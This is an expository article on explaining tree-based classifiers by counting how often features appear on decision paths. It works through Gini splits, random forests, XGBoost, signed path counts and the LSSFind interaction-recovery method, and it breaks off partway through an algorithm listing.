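# Explaining tree-based classifiers by how often features appear on decision paths

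## How tree-based classifiers reach a decision

A decision tree classifies an input by putting it through a chain of tests, each on a single feature. A feature is any recorded property of the input, such as a patient's age or whether an email contains a link. Most tree-based classifiers used in practice combine many trees, either as a random forest or as boosted trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) called tree-based models the most popular non-linear models in use, and listed finance, medicine and manufacturing among the fields that use them. People who act on a prediction often want to know which features it depended on. One approach is to count how often each feature appears in the tests that the input went through. What they can learn from this count depends on how the trees are built and how their outputs are combined.

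### Splits, paths and leaves

A tree starts at its root, a node that compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input down one of two branches. This test is called a split. Each branch leads to another split or to a leaf, where testing stops and the input receives a class. The splits an input passes through from root to leaf make up its decision path.

A doctoral thesis by Louppe (2014), *Understanding Random Forests*, contains a tree with two splits. Its inputs have two numerical features, X₁ and X₂, both between 0 and 1. The root tests whether X₁ is at most 0.7. Inputs above 0.7 go straight to a leaf with class c₂. The rest go to a second split, which leads to class c₂ if X₂ is at most 0.5 and to class c₁ otherwise. An input with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 0.7 therefore passes through both splits and is classified as c₁. An input with X₁ = 0.9 reaches its leaf after one test, without the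 tree testing X₂. Paths through the same tree can differ in length and in the features tested. In larger trees, a numerical feature can also recur on one path, with a different threshold each time.

### Growing a tree

A training algorithm builds the tree from examples with known classes. Ideally it would find the smallest tree that classifies those examples as well as possible, but that problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Practical algorithms are therefore greedy. At each node they choose the split that looks best, without considering the splits that could follow, and they don't revise it later.

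To rank the splits, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed the classes are at a node. A common one is the Gini impurity,

$$i(t) = \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the training examples at node $t$ that belong to class $k$. It is 0 when all the examples share a class. With two classes it peaks at 0.5, when they are equally common. The value of a split is its impurity decrease, meaning the impurity before the split minus the weighted average of the impurities after it:

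$$\Delta i = i(t) - q_L\, i(t_L) - q_R\, i(t_R).$$

Here $q_L$ and $q_R$ are the shares of the node's examples that go left and right.

Louppe supplies a toy training set on which one can do the sum by hand. It has ten examples, two of class c₁ and eight of class c₂, and three yes/no features. The impurity at the root is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A split on X₁ sends five examples each way. Both c₁ examples land in the "no" branch together with three c₂ examples, which gives an impurity of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The "yes" branch holds only c₂ examples, so its impurity is 0. The decrease is 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.48 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.08. The same sum for the other two features gives much less:

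| Root split on | "No" branch | "Yes" branch | Impurity decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 c₁, 3 c₂ | 5 c₂ | 0.080 |
| X₂ | 2 c₁, 4 c₂ | 4 c₂ | 0.053 |
| X₃ | 1 c₁, 5 c₂ | 1 c₁, 3 c₂ | 0.003 |

X₁ wins, and the algorithm starts again inside each branch. The "yes" branch is already pure and becomes a leaf. In the "no" branch, a split on X₂ separates the two classes completely, and the tree is finished. X₃ appears nowhere in it. (Had the algorithm begun with X₂, it would have needed one more split, on X₁, and the resulting tree would classify every possible input in the same way.)

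Counting the mistakes each split removes would not help choose the root in this example. Whichever of the three features the root tests, c₂ stays the majority class in both branches, so the tree's prediction never changes and no split removes any mistakes. Gini impurity takes into account the five examples that the split on X₁ permanently separates from the rest, even though this improves accuracy only at the next split.

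Numerical features need a threshold as well. The algorithm sorts the examples by the feature's value, tries a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values, and then compares the best thresholds across features. It stops splitting a node when the node's examples all belong to one class or all have the same feature values. Users often stop growth earlier, for example by limiting the tree's depth. Each leaf then predicts the majority class of its examples.

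### Random forests

A single tree is sensitive to small changes in its training data. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) reports that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error on new cases. Single trees are also only moderately accurate. Growing many different trees and combining them reduces both problems.

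The best-known method for building a forest, from Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001), uses randomness twice. First, the algorithm draws a training set for each tree from the original set with replacement, so some examples occur several times and about 37 per cent don't occur at all. This step alone is called bagging. Second, at every node the algorithm draws a small random group of candidate features and finds the best split using only those. The trees grow to full size, each casts one vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree. On images of handwritten ZIP code digits, Breiman found an error of 17.1 per cent for one tree and 6.2 per cent for a forest, but on diabetes data the errors were similar (25.3 and 24.2 per cent).

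Why restrict the candidates, when the best split may well lie outside the draw? The standard answer is that averaging only helps if the trees make different errors. Suppose a forest averages the numerical outputs of $B$ trees, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two trees is $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2.$$

A forest of 100 trees has about half the variance of a single tree if the correlation between trees is 0.5, and about 11 per cent if it is 0.1. Adding trees reduces only the part of the variance that does not come from this correlation. If one feature is much stronger than the rest, trees that are free to pick it will nearly all split on it first and end up alike. Random forests therefore consider only a random subset of features at each node, and *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018)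 reports the square root of the number of features as a reasonable size for that subset. With 100 features and 10 candidates per node, the strongest feature is unavailable at nine nodes in ten on average, so the algorithm has to split on something else. This lets in features with a moderate effect that the strong one would otherwise mask.

Limiting each node to a few randomly chosen candidate features makes the individual trees less accurate, sometimes much less. Breiman simulated a problem with ten classes and 1,000 yes/no features, none of which carried much information. With ten candidates per node, the average tree misclassified 65 per cent of cases, while the forest misclassified 3.0 per cent. Examining one of those trees to see how the forest worked would have meant studying a classifier that was usually wrong.

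Researchers disagree about what else the random candidates do. Mentch and Zhou, in *Randomization as Regularization* (2019), argue that limiting the number of candidates reduces overfitting, much like the penalty that keeps coefficients small in some forms of linear regression. On their account, forests should beat bagging mainly where the data are noisy. Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, dispute the claim about noise. They built a data set with little noise, in which the outcome rises steadily with X₁ but drops sharply in a narrow band of X₂, between 0.6 and 0.65. A tree needs two successive splits on X₂ to isolate the band, and the first achieves little by itself, so a greedy algorithm that can use either feature tends to split on X₁ and miss the band. When X₁ is not among the random candidates, the algorithm has to try X₂. The forest's mean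 squared error on new data was 0.029, against 0.046 for bagging. Both accounts can be true of different data sets, but the second shows that random candidates can change which patterns a forest detects, as well as make its output more stable.

### Boosted trees

In boosting, the algorithm grows the trees one after another, and each new tree goes after the error that the earlier ones have left. A leaf holds a score, positive or negative, where a classification tree would hold a class. The model adds up the scores of the leaves that the input reaches,

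$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score from tree $k$. In a two-class problem, a high total points to one class and a low total to the other.

Growing is greedy here too, with a different yardstick. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, a widely used boosting system, start from a loss function that measures how far the current predictions are from the truth. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of its first and second derivatives, with respect to the current predictions, over the examples at a node. The best score for a leaf is then $-G/(H+\lambda)$, where the constant $\lambda$ keeps scores small. Write $S$ for the quantity $G^2/(H+\lambda)$, which is larger the more a single leaf at that node could reduce the loss. The value of a split is

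$$\tfrac{1}{2}(S_L + S_R - S) - \gamma,$$

where $S_L$ and $S_R$ are the same quantity for the left and right branches, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for the extra leaf. This plays the part that the impurity decrease plays in a classification tree. The algorithm also scales down the scores of each new tree by a constant factor, which leaves later trees something to correct.

XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes random forests and boosted trees as the same kind of model, trained differently. In both, an input follows one decision path per tree. Each tree in a voting forest carries the same weight, but a boosted tree can change the total score a lot or hardly at all, depending on which leaf the input reaches.

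### A spam filter with three trees

The invented email filter below is a forest small enough to follow by hand. It classifies emails by three yes/no features: F (the message contains the word "free"), L (it contains a link) and K (the recipient knows the sender).

- Tree 1 tests F. If F is no, the output is "not spam". If F is yes, the tree tests L, and the output is "spam" if L is yes and "not spam" if it is no.
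- Tree 2 tests K. If K is yes, the output is "not spam". If K is no, the tree tests L, and again the output is "spam" if L is yes and "not spam" if it is no.
- Tree 3 tests L. If L is no, the output is "not spam". If L is yes, the tree tests F, and a yes gives "spam". If F is no, it goes on to test K, and the output is "spam" if K is no and "not spam" if K is yes.

The majority of the three outputs decides. Take a message that contains the word "free" and a link and comes from an unknown sender, so that F = yes, L = yes and K = no. With a plus for each "yes" branch and a minus for each "no" branch, its paths are:

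| Tree | Decision path | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F+ L+ | spam |
| 2 | K− L+ | spam |
| 3 | L+ F+ | spam |

All three trees vote for spam. Tree 3 reaches its leaf without testing K, because the "yes" on F already determines its output. If the same message lacked the word "free", tree 1 would stop at F− with "not spam", tree 2 would follow the same path as before, and tree 3 would take the longer path L+ F− K− to "spam". The message would still be classified as spam, by two votes to one.

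### Explaining a model and explaining a prediction

A global explanation describes how the whole model works, while a local explanation accounts for its output on one input. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) draws a similar distinction. For this filter, "No message without a link is ever classified as spam" is a true global statement about the three trees. The table of paths above can be used to build a local explanation, since it concerns a single message and would look different for another.

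A drawing of a single tree of modest size can serve as the global explanation, and the path an input takes through it can serve as the local one. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. He didn't draw attention to a split on one district with long delays, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in that district were slow. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but gave forests an F, because working out how 100 trees had arrived at a vote was, in his words, "a Herculean task".

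A forest of 500 trees in which a typical path has 15 splits puts each input through 7,500 tests, with the same features recurring at different thresholds and alongside different features. The list of those tests is a complete record of how the input reached its 500 leaves, but nobody can take it in, so Lundberg and colleagues dismiss reporting the decision path as unhelpful for models of many trees. Counting how often each feature appears reduces the list to one number per feature.

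## What exactly is counted, and what makes a split positive

The spam filter has seven splits, and the example message (with "free", a link and an unknown sender) goes through six tests on its way to three leaves. A count can cover the seven splits or the six tests. The choice matters for K, because two of the model's splits use it but the message reaches only one of them. The numbers also depend on how the count treats repeated tests, weak splits, depth and the branch taken. Many of the resulting measures are called "frequency".

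### Counting splits in the whole model

The simplest count ignores inputs altogether. In a model of $B$ trees, let $s_b(j)$ be the number of splits in tree $b$ that use feature $j$. The split count of the feature is

$$C_j = \sum_{b=1}^{B} s_b(j).$$

In the filter, the count is 3 for L and 2 each for F and K. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* calls this count "weight". The R version of the package, documented in XGBoost's *Feature importance*, divides the count by the total number of splits and calls the percentage "Frequency", which in the filter is 43 per cent for L and 29 per cent each for F and K.

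*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses a different denominator. Each tree scores 1 if it uses the feature anywhere and 0 if it doesn't, and the average score is the share of trees that use the feature:

$$U_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[s_b(j) \ge 1].$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has 100 trees, and only one of them splits on age, 40 times. Age then has a split count of 40 and appears in 1 per cent of trees. If 40 trees each split on age once instead, the split count is still 40, but age appears in 40 per cent of trees. The share of trees is less useful when trees are large, because most features then appear in nearly every tree.

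In a random forest, the trees are independent draws from the same procedure once the data are fixed. The share therefore estimates a probability, and growing more trees makes the estimate more precise. Boosted trees are not independent. If the algorithm uses a feature in each of the first 20 trees and never again, the feature's share is 20 per cent after 100 trees and 2 per cent after 1,000.

### Counting along decision paths

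To explain a single prediction, one counts only the splits that the input $x$ passes through. The path frequency of feature $j$ is the share of trees in which it lies on the input's path:

$$P_j(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ is on the path of } x \text{ in tree } b\,].$$

For the example message, this share is 100 per cent for L, 67 per cent for F and 33 per cent for K. To apply the same formula to signed features, one checks whether, for example, L+ or K− is on the path. $P_{j+}(x)$ and $P_{j-}(x)$ denote the two shares.

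Averaging path frequency over $n$ inputs turns it into a global measure:

$$\bar{P}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_j(x_i).$$

Three yes/no features allow eight different messages. With each of the eight given equal weight, the counts for the filter are:

| Count | L | F | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of all splits | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Share of trees that use the feature | 100% | 67% | 67% |
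| Path count for the message | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Path frequency for the message | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Path frequency averaged over eight messages | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| Signed path count for the message | L+ 3 | F+ 2 | K− 1 |
| Positive-split count for the message | 3 | 2 | 0 |

F and K have the same split count, but F has the higher average path frequency. Each is the root of one tree, where every message reaches it, but in tree 3 half of the messages reach the split on F and only a quarter reach the split on K.

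This weighting holds in general. Let $r_t$ be the share of inputs that reach split $t$. On average, an input goes through

$$\sum_{t \text{ on } j} r_t$$

tests on feature $j$, where the sum runs over all splits that use $j$. If no path tests the feature twice, dividing this by $B$ gives $\bar{P}_j$. (If some do, the sum runs only over the first split on $j$ along each path.) The split count is the same sum with every $r_t$ replaced by 1. Imagine a tree whose root splits on age and whose 1,024 nodes ten levels down all split on income, with neither feature used anywhere else. Every input passes one test on age and one on income, so the two have equal path frequency. Their split counts are 1 and 1,024.

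Averaged path frequency therefore depends on which inputs are averaged. If no message in a mailbox contains "free", half contain a link and half come from known senders, each of the filter's three features averages exactly 50 per cent. *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* (2021) uses random paths instead of a chosen set of inputs. Each path starts at the root and goes left or right with equal probability at each split, so a path with $d$ splits has probability $2^{-d}$. A feature's depth-weighted prevalence is the probability that such a path includes it. For the filter, this equals the average over the eight messages. On real data, depth-weighted prevalence can differ greatly from averaged path frequency, since a split may send 99 per cent of inputs one way.

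### Repeated tests, weak splits and path length

A patient aged 50 might pass through four tests in one tree: age > 40, blood pressure ≤ 140, age ≤ 60 and age > 45. Counting every test gives a count of 3 for age and 1 for blood pressure. Path frequency, as defined above, counts each feature once. Counting repeats favours numerical features, because a path can usefully test a yes/no feature only once.

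Repeats also complicate the signs, since this path contains both age+ and age−. The usual solution is a first-appearance rule, which counts only the first split on each feature, with the sign it has there. The 2021 work uses this rule, as does its successor for single predictions, *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2025). The patient's path then reduces to age+ and blood pressure−, and the upper limit on age is lost. That can matter when the model has learned a narrow band, like the one between 0.6 and 0.65 in Liu and Mazumder's data. An input inside the band passes a test in each direction, and the sign kept depends on which threshold the algorithm happened to choose first.

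*Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) keeps both limits when describing a path. It merges the tests on each feature into one interval, here 45 < age ≤ 60, and drops the test age > 40 because age > 45 is stricter. It also puts features with a lower bound in one group and features with an upper bound in another, so age belongs to both.

The last splits in a fully grown tree separate only a handful of training examples and may not be worth counting. Vuk and colleagues leave out every split whose impurity decrease is below a constant $\epsilon$. They weight the decrease by the share of all training examples that reach the node, so a split deep in the tree is counted only if it reduces impurity at its node by a very large amount. XGBoost has a comparable threshold, $\gamma$, but applies it during training, so the model never contains the weak splits.

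Such a threshold can remove informative features as well as noise. In the tree grown from Louppe's toy data, the root split on X₁ has a decrease of 0.08, and the split on X₂ below it has a weighted decrease of 0.24 (0.5 × 0.48). With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold removes X₁ from every path in the tree, although X₂ separates the classes cleanly only after the split on X₁. Anyone who programs the count also has to decide how the threshold combines with the first-appearance rule. Read literally, the formula drops a feature whose first split on the path is weak, even if a later split on it is strong. A remark in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests* suggests using the first split that clears the threshold instead.

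Path length matters too. Epifanio (2017), in *Intervention in prediction measure*, works out what percentage of the tests on an input's path use each feature, then averages the percentages over the trees:

$$E_j(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{m_b(j,x)}{d_b(x)},$$

where $m_b(j,x)$ is the number of tests on feature $j$ along the path in tree $b$, repeats included, and $d_b(x)$ is the number of tests on that path. For a training example, Epifanio uses only the trees that did not have the example in their own training set. Averaging over a class or over all cases then gives a measure for that class or for the whole model.

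On the example message, where every path has two tests, Epifanio's measure ranks the features in the same order as path frequency, with 50 per cent for L, 33 for F and 17 for K. If the message lacks the word "free", the paths become F−, K− L+ and L+ F− K−. Each feature is then on two of the three paths, so they tie at 67 per cent on path frequency. Epifanio's measure puts F ahead with 44 per cent, against 28 for each of the others, because F is the only test in tree 1. This is defensible, since the test on F settled tree 1's output by itself, but that output was "not spam", whereas the forest predicted "spam".

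All these formulas give every tree the same weight, which suits a voting forest better than boosted trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi, 2024) uses a depth-based count that allows a separate weight for each tree.

### Position in the tree

Di Teodoro and colleagues take the splits at one level of all the trees and calculate the share that use each feature. In a forest of 100 trees for diagnosing heart disease, they found that 66 per cent of the roots split on the result of a thallium stress test, while the patient's sex appeared only at the last level of splits. A single count of splits across all levels would not distinguish early use from late use.

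The data in *Leveraging Random Forests explainability for predictive modeling of children's conduct problems* show that a variable's share of the splits can change greatly with depth. One variable, labelled CP.1, is the root of all 250 trees and accounts for 84 per cent of the splits one level down. Five levels below the root it accounts for 3 per cent, and 18 of the 19 other variables appear more often. A share at a deep level can also be based on few splits. The filter has one split two levels below the root, in tree 3, so K has a level frequency of 100 per cent there.

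Minimal depth gives each feature one number per tree, the distance from the root to the nearest split on that feature. A root split has depth 0, and lower values suggest greater importance. Di Teodoro and colleagues object that the measure discards every later use of the feature. Google's *Variable importances*, part of a course on decision forests, lists a variant that averages the depth of first occurrence over all paths.

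The analyst also has to decide how to treat trees that never use a feature. If those trees are left out of the feature's average, the average minimal depth in the filter is 0.5 for F, 0.67 for L and 1 for K, so F ranks first. A common alternative gives a missing feature the depth of the whole tree, which is 2 for trees 1 and 2. The averages are then 0.67 for L, 1 for F and 1.33 for K, so L ranks first.

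### What software and studies call frequency

The frequency that most software reports is the split count. LightGBM, a boosting library, calls it "split" and uses it by default in its importance plots unless the model object specifies another measure. ELI5, a library for explaining models, offers it as "weight" but defaults to gain, which measures how much the splits improved the model. Google's course calls it the number of nodes. The measure is old and has a poor reputation, and *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* calls it "naive".

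Counts along the path are rarer. *feature_frequencies.H2OModel*, a function in the machine-learning platform H2O, returns how many times each feature occurs on the prediction path for each input row. The Python library scikit-learn has a method that lists the nodes an input visits, and scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* shows how to look up the feature and the branch at each node, but users have to count the features themselves.

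Published studies often report several measures together. Zdravković (2025), in *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting*, trained 100 boosted trees to predict the hourly heat supplied by a district heating system. Outdoor temperature had the highest split count, the heat supplied at the same hour on the previous day had the highest gain, and the temperature at that earlier hour had the highest "cover". In XGBoost, "cover" is the average coverage of a feature's splits, and a split's coverage is related to the number of training examples that reach it. Zdravković takes the high cover to mean that the feature was relevant to most cases. An average per split can't establish that, because a feature used only once, at the root of one tree in 100, could have the highest cover. XGBoost also offers "total_cover", which adds up the coverage of all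 the feature's splits and is therefore closer to a path count averaged over the training data.

### Three meanings of "positive"

These tools report how often a feature appears but not which branch the input took, except for scikit-learn's example, which prints the direction of each test. Some explanations use the branch and count only "positive" splits. "Positive" has at least three meanings in work on trees.

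A split can be positive in the sense that the input takes the "yes" or "greater than" branch. The plus signs in the filter's paths have this meaning, and so does "positive split" from here on. Kumbier, Basu and colleagues (2018) use the sign this way in *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests*, as do Vuk and colleagues.

A split can also be positive because it raises the score of the class in question. ELI5 explains predictions using the score at each node. A feature's contribution is the change in score at the splits on the path that use it.

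Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, call a whole path positive if it ends in a leaf labelled with the positive class. They use such paths to find changes that would turn an advertisement rated as low-quality into one rated as high-quality. Every split on a positive path, whichever branch the path takes, helps define a region that the tree assigns to the positive class.

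The filter shows that the three can disagree. Let the score of a node be the share of the possible messages reaching it that the tree goes on to label as spam, with all eight equally likely. Four of the splits compare as follows:

| Tree and message | Split | Branch | Spam score before and after | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: "free", no link | F+ | yes | 25% → 50% | not spam |
| Tree 2: link, unknown sender | K− | no | 25% → 50% | spam |
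| Tree 2: known sender | K+ | yes | 25% → 0% | not spam |
| Tree 3: link, no "free", unknown sender | F− | no | 75% → 50% | spam |

K− is a "no" answer that makes spam more likely and is on a path to "spam", while K+ is a "yes" answer that rules spam out. In tree 3, F− lowers the spam score, but the path still ends in "spam" because the next test, on K, raises the score from 50 to 100 per cent.

With more than two classes, we have to say which class a split is positive for. In scikit-learn's example, a small tree classifies irises into three species, and its second split tests whether petal length is at most 4.95 cm. The "at most" branch raises the share of one species from 45 to 92 per cent, and the "greater than" branch raises the share of another from 55 to 97 per cent.

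XGBoost always states its test as "less than", so the "Yes" column in its table of splits gives the branch for low values. If a feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, "Yes" means that the word is absent. Someone who counted "Yes" branches as positive splits would therefore be counting the negative ones.

### Changing how a feature is stored

The example message has positive-split counts of 3 for L, 2 for F and 0 for K. Suppose K is replaced by its opposite, U, which is yes when the sender is unknown. The message still follows the same branch of tree 2 to the same leaf, but the path changes from K− L+ to U+ L+. The sender's positive count therefore rises from 0 to 1, even though the predictions for all eight possible messages stay the same.

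Numerical features behave in the same way. A model can store a patient's age or the patient's year of birth. Older patients take the "greater than" branch with the first and the "at most" branch with the second, so positive splits on age become negative splits on year of birth. Path frequency without signs doesn't change. As long as each feature counts only once per path,

$$P_j(x) = P_{j+}(x) + P_{j-}(x),$$

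and reversing the feature just swaps the two terms on the right. A table that gives both terms loses nothing. If only $P_{j+}(x)$ appears, part of the result comes from a decision that somebody made when preparing the data, perhaps with no thought of explanation.

Even when the coding is fixed, the sign is sometimes ambiguous. Vuk and colleagues note that a rule about a single feature can be written in either direction. A score that goes up by 2 when X is at most 5 is the same as a score that starts 2 higher and goes down by 2 when X is above 5. So they accept both signs as correct for these rules, and for a given input they use the sign that matches the input's value for that feature.

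### When counting only positive splits makes sense

The strongest case for counting only positive splits comes from text classification. Suppose a classifier has a yes/no feature for each of 10,000 words, and a message contains 100 of them. A typical path through a tree will consist largely of tests for words the message lacks. People can check an explanation such as "it contains 'free' and 'prize'" against the message, but a list of forty missing words is much harder to use. The coding is also less arbitrary here than with K, because few people would store a word as "absent = yes".

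Leaving out the "no" answers is also reasonable for categories. A data set may store a customer's country as one yes/no column per country. A path for a French customer could run through "Germany: no", "Spain: no" and "France: yes". The "yes" implies both "no" answers, so leaving them out loses little, at least on paths that reach the "yes".

The drawback is that predictions can depend on what is absent, which positive counts don't capture. An email from an unknown sender with no link and no "free" follows the paths F−, K− L− and L−. All three trees vote "not spam", but every positive count is 0, so the explanation is blank.

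A feature's absence can also be informative. Kumbier and colleagues study enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, and the proteins that regulate them. In their notation, a plus marks a protein as a potential activator and a minus as a potential repressor, one that tends to be scarce when the enhancer is active. They also describe a hypothetical case in which some enhancers are active when two proteins are both plentiful and others when both are scarce. A positive count would pick up the first group but miss the second.

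Their measure of prevalence keeps both signs and separates the predicted classes. For each tree, they take the inputs that the tree assigns to a class and calculate the share whose path contains a given signed feature or combination. They then average these shares over the trees. With the eight possible messages weighted equally, the prevalences for "spam" are 100 per cent for L+, 56 for F+, 44 for K− and 11 for F−. An unknown sender (K−) is almost as common on the paths to "spam" as the word "free" (F+), although its positive count is 0 for every message.

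## When frequent features are provably the right ones

Kumbier and colleagues built their prevalence measure to find proteins that work together to switch on an enhancer. They treated features that recur on decision paths as clues to the biology and used the forest only to collect them. This works only if the frequent features shaped the outcomes in the data, and are not merely ones that the trees happened to test. Statisticians have proved that, for one class of data sets, a suitable count finds exactly the features that shaped the outcomes.

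### From recurring groups to a proof

The work began with Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*. Checking every possible group of features quickly becomes impractical, since 50 features form about 2 million groups of five and 10 billion groups of ten. Their method, iterative random forests, takes the groups from decision paths instead:

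1. Grow a forest and record each feature's total impurity decrease. Grow another forest in which features with a large decrease are more likely to be among the candidates at a node, and repeat this several times. The later forests tend to use the same features near the top of their trees.
2. Pick several paths at random from one class, list the features on each, and keep only the features common to all the lists. Do this many times.
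3. Run the search again on resampled versions of the data, and score each group by the share of runs in which it turns up.

A group that appears on 90 per cent of the paths has a 59 per cent chance of remaining in the intersection of five paths, compared with 3 per cent for a group on half the paths. In the spam filter, intersecting the spam paths F+ L+, K− L+ and L+ F− K− leaves only L.

In simulations, the method recovered rules with up to eight features, while an ordinary forest rarely found groups of more than two. Basu and colleagues then applied it to 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos. Twenty pairs of proteins appeared in more than half of the runs, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80 per cent of these pairs. That is encouraging, but the fruit-fly embryo is well studied, so a fair share of randomly chosen pairs might also have reported interactions.

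Kumbier and colleagues added the signs. They simulated outcomes from a single four-feature rule, using real, highly correlated protein measurements as the features. Adding signs raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.8 to 0.99, where 1 means that every correct group ranks above every wrong one. They also added checks, because features often share paths after the reweighting whether or not they interact. A group must be more common on paths to one class than on paths to the other, appear more often than it would if one of its features appeared independently of the rest, and predict the class more precisely than the same group with any one feature removed. On the fruit-fly data, this version found Giant, Krüppel and Hunchback, one of the few trios of proteins that experiments had already confirmed act together.

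A later application shows that the forest need not be accurate to find interactions. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) searched for gene variants that jointly affect heart-muscle mass in 29,661 people. Their forest correctly placed people in the high-mass or low-mass half only 55 per cent of the time. Yet when they took pairs of genes from its top groups and silenced them in lab-grown heart cells, two pairs changed cell size by an amount different from the sum of the two genes' separate effects.

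These successes don't explain why recurring groups should be the right ones. In *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, Behr, Wang and colleagues gave a proof for a simplified method called LSSFind. It uses a fixed threshold on impurity decrease instead of the reweighting, and depth-weighted prevalence instead of the intersections. LSSFind looks for rules that hold across a data set. In December 2025, Vuk and colleagues extended it to single predictions with LocalLSSFind, which they revised in June 2026.

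### Data made of threshold rules

Proving that a method finds the right features requires a definition of "right". Here the definition comes from an assumption about how the data arose, namely that the average outcome is a sum of threshold rules. Suppose every patient has a baseline risk of 10 per cent for some complication. The risk rises by 30 percentage points if the patient is over 70 and has a blood pressure above 140, and by 20 percentage points if the patient weighs over 100 kg and exercises for at most an hour a week. Each increase applies only if the patient meets both of the rule's conditions.

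In general, with $M$ rules,

$$E(Y \mid X) = \beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m \prod_{k \in S_m} \mathbf{1}[X_k \lessgtr c_k].$$

Here $S_m$ is the group of features in rule $m$, and $\beta_m$ is the amount the rule adds or subtracts when it holds. Each condition compares a feature $X_k$ with its threshold $c_k$, and ≶ stands for "at most" or "greater than", depending on the feature. Features that occur in a rule are signal features, and all others are noise.

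Behr and colleagues call this the locally spiky sparse (LSS) model. They chose it because many biological processes switch on at a threshold. It also gives a precise definition of interaction, in which features interact if they belong to the same rule. The usual definition, a departure from additivity, depends on the scale of the outcome. As Vuk and colleagues point out, taking logarithms turns a product of two features into a sum.

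For a single input, the right features are those in the rules it satisfies. A patient aged 75 with a blood pressure of 150, who weighs 70 kg and exercises three hours a week, has a risk of 40 per cent. The correct local answer for this patient is the group age+, blood pressure+.

### Why the score is multiplied by 2 to the power s

Depth-weighted prevalence can also be defined for a group of features. For a group $S$ of signed features, $D(S)$ is the probability that a random path through a random tree includes all of them. As before, splits with an impurity decrease below $\epsilon$ don't count.

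Behr and colleagues work through a case with two features and one rule: the average outcome is 1 if X₁ and X₂ are both at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The two features are interchangeable, so with unlimited data half the trees start with X₁ and half with X₂. In a tree that starts with X₁, inputs above 0.5 go straight to a leaf, because the rule can no longer hold. The others go on to a split on X₂. The prevalences are then easy to find:

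| Group | Trees starting with X₁ | Trees starting with X₂ | $D(S)$ | $2^s D(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁− X₂− (the rule) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| X₁− | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.75 |
| X₁+ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.75 |
| X₁− X₂+ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.5 |
| X₁+ X₂+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rescaling in the last column, X₁− alone would beat the complete rule. Larger groups are at a disadvantage because a random path has to turn the right way more often to include them. One can correct for this exactly:

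1. Imagine tossing a coin for each feature in advance, to settle which way the random path will turn when it first meets that feature.
2. A group of $s$ signed features can appear on the path only if all $s$ coins match its signs, which has probability $2^{-s}$.
3. The path must also reach a split on every feature in the group. So $D(S) \le 2^{-s}$, for any data and any forest.
4. Multiplying by $2^s$ cancels the coin tosses. The result is the probability that the path meets every feature in the group, given that it turns the right way at each one it meets.

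For a true rule, this probability approaches 1. If the path has met only some of the rule's features and turned the right way at each, the outcome still depends on the others, so a deep enough tree tests them too. X₁− alone reaches only 0.75, because in a quarter of cases the path meets X₂ first and turns to the "greater than" side, after which X₁ no longer affects the outcome. Groups that contain a noise feature also fall short of 1, because splits on noise reduce impurity too little to count.

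A combination of several complete rules also reaches a score of 1. In the patient example, the group of all four signed features reaches 1 even though it contains two separate rules. LSSFind therefore discards any group that contains a smaller group with a high enough score.

### From the whole data set to one input

To find the rules behind one prediction, LocalLSSFind adds a second measure, path prevalence. For a group $S$ and an input $x$, this is the share of trees in which the path of $x$ includes the whole group:

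$$P_S(x) = \Pr\big(S \text{ is on the path of } x \text{ in a random tree}\big).$$

Splits with an impurity decrease below $\epsilon$ are again left out, so for a single signed feature this is path frequency without the weak splits. It needs no factor of $2^s$, since the values of $x$ determine every turn. Given limits $\eta_D$ and $\eta_P$ and a maximum group size, the algorithm runs as follows:

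1. Grow a random forest.
2. List all groups, up to the maximum size, with $2^s D(S) \ge 1 - \eta_D$.
3. Remove every group that contains a smaller group on the list.
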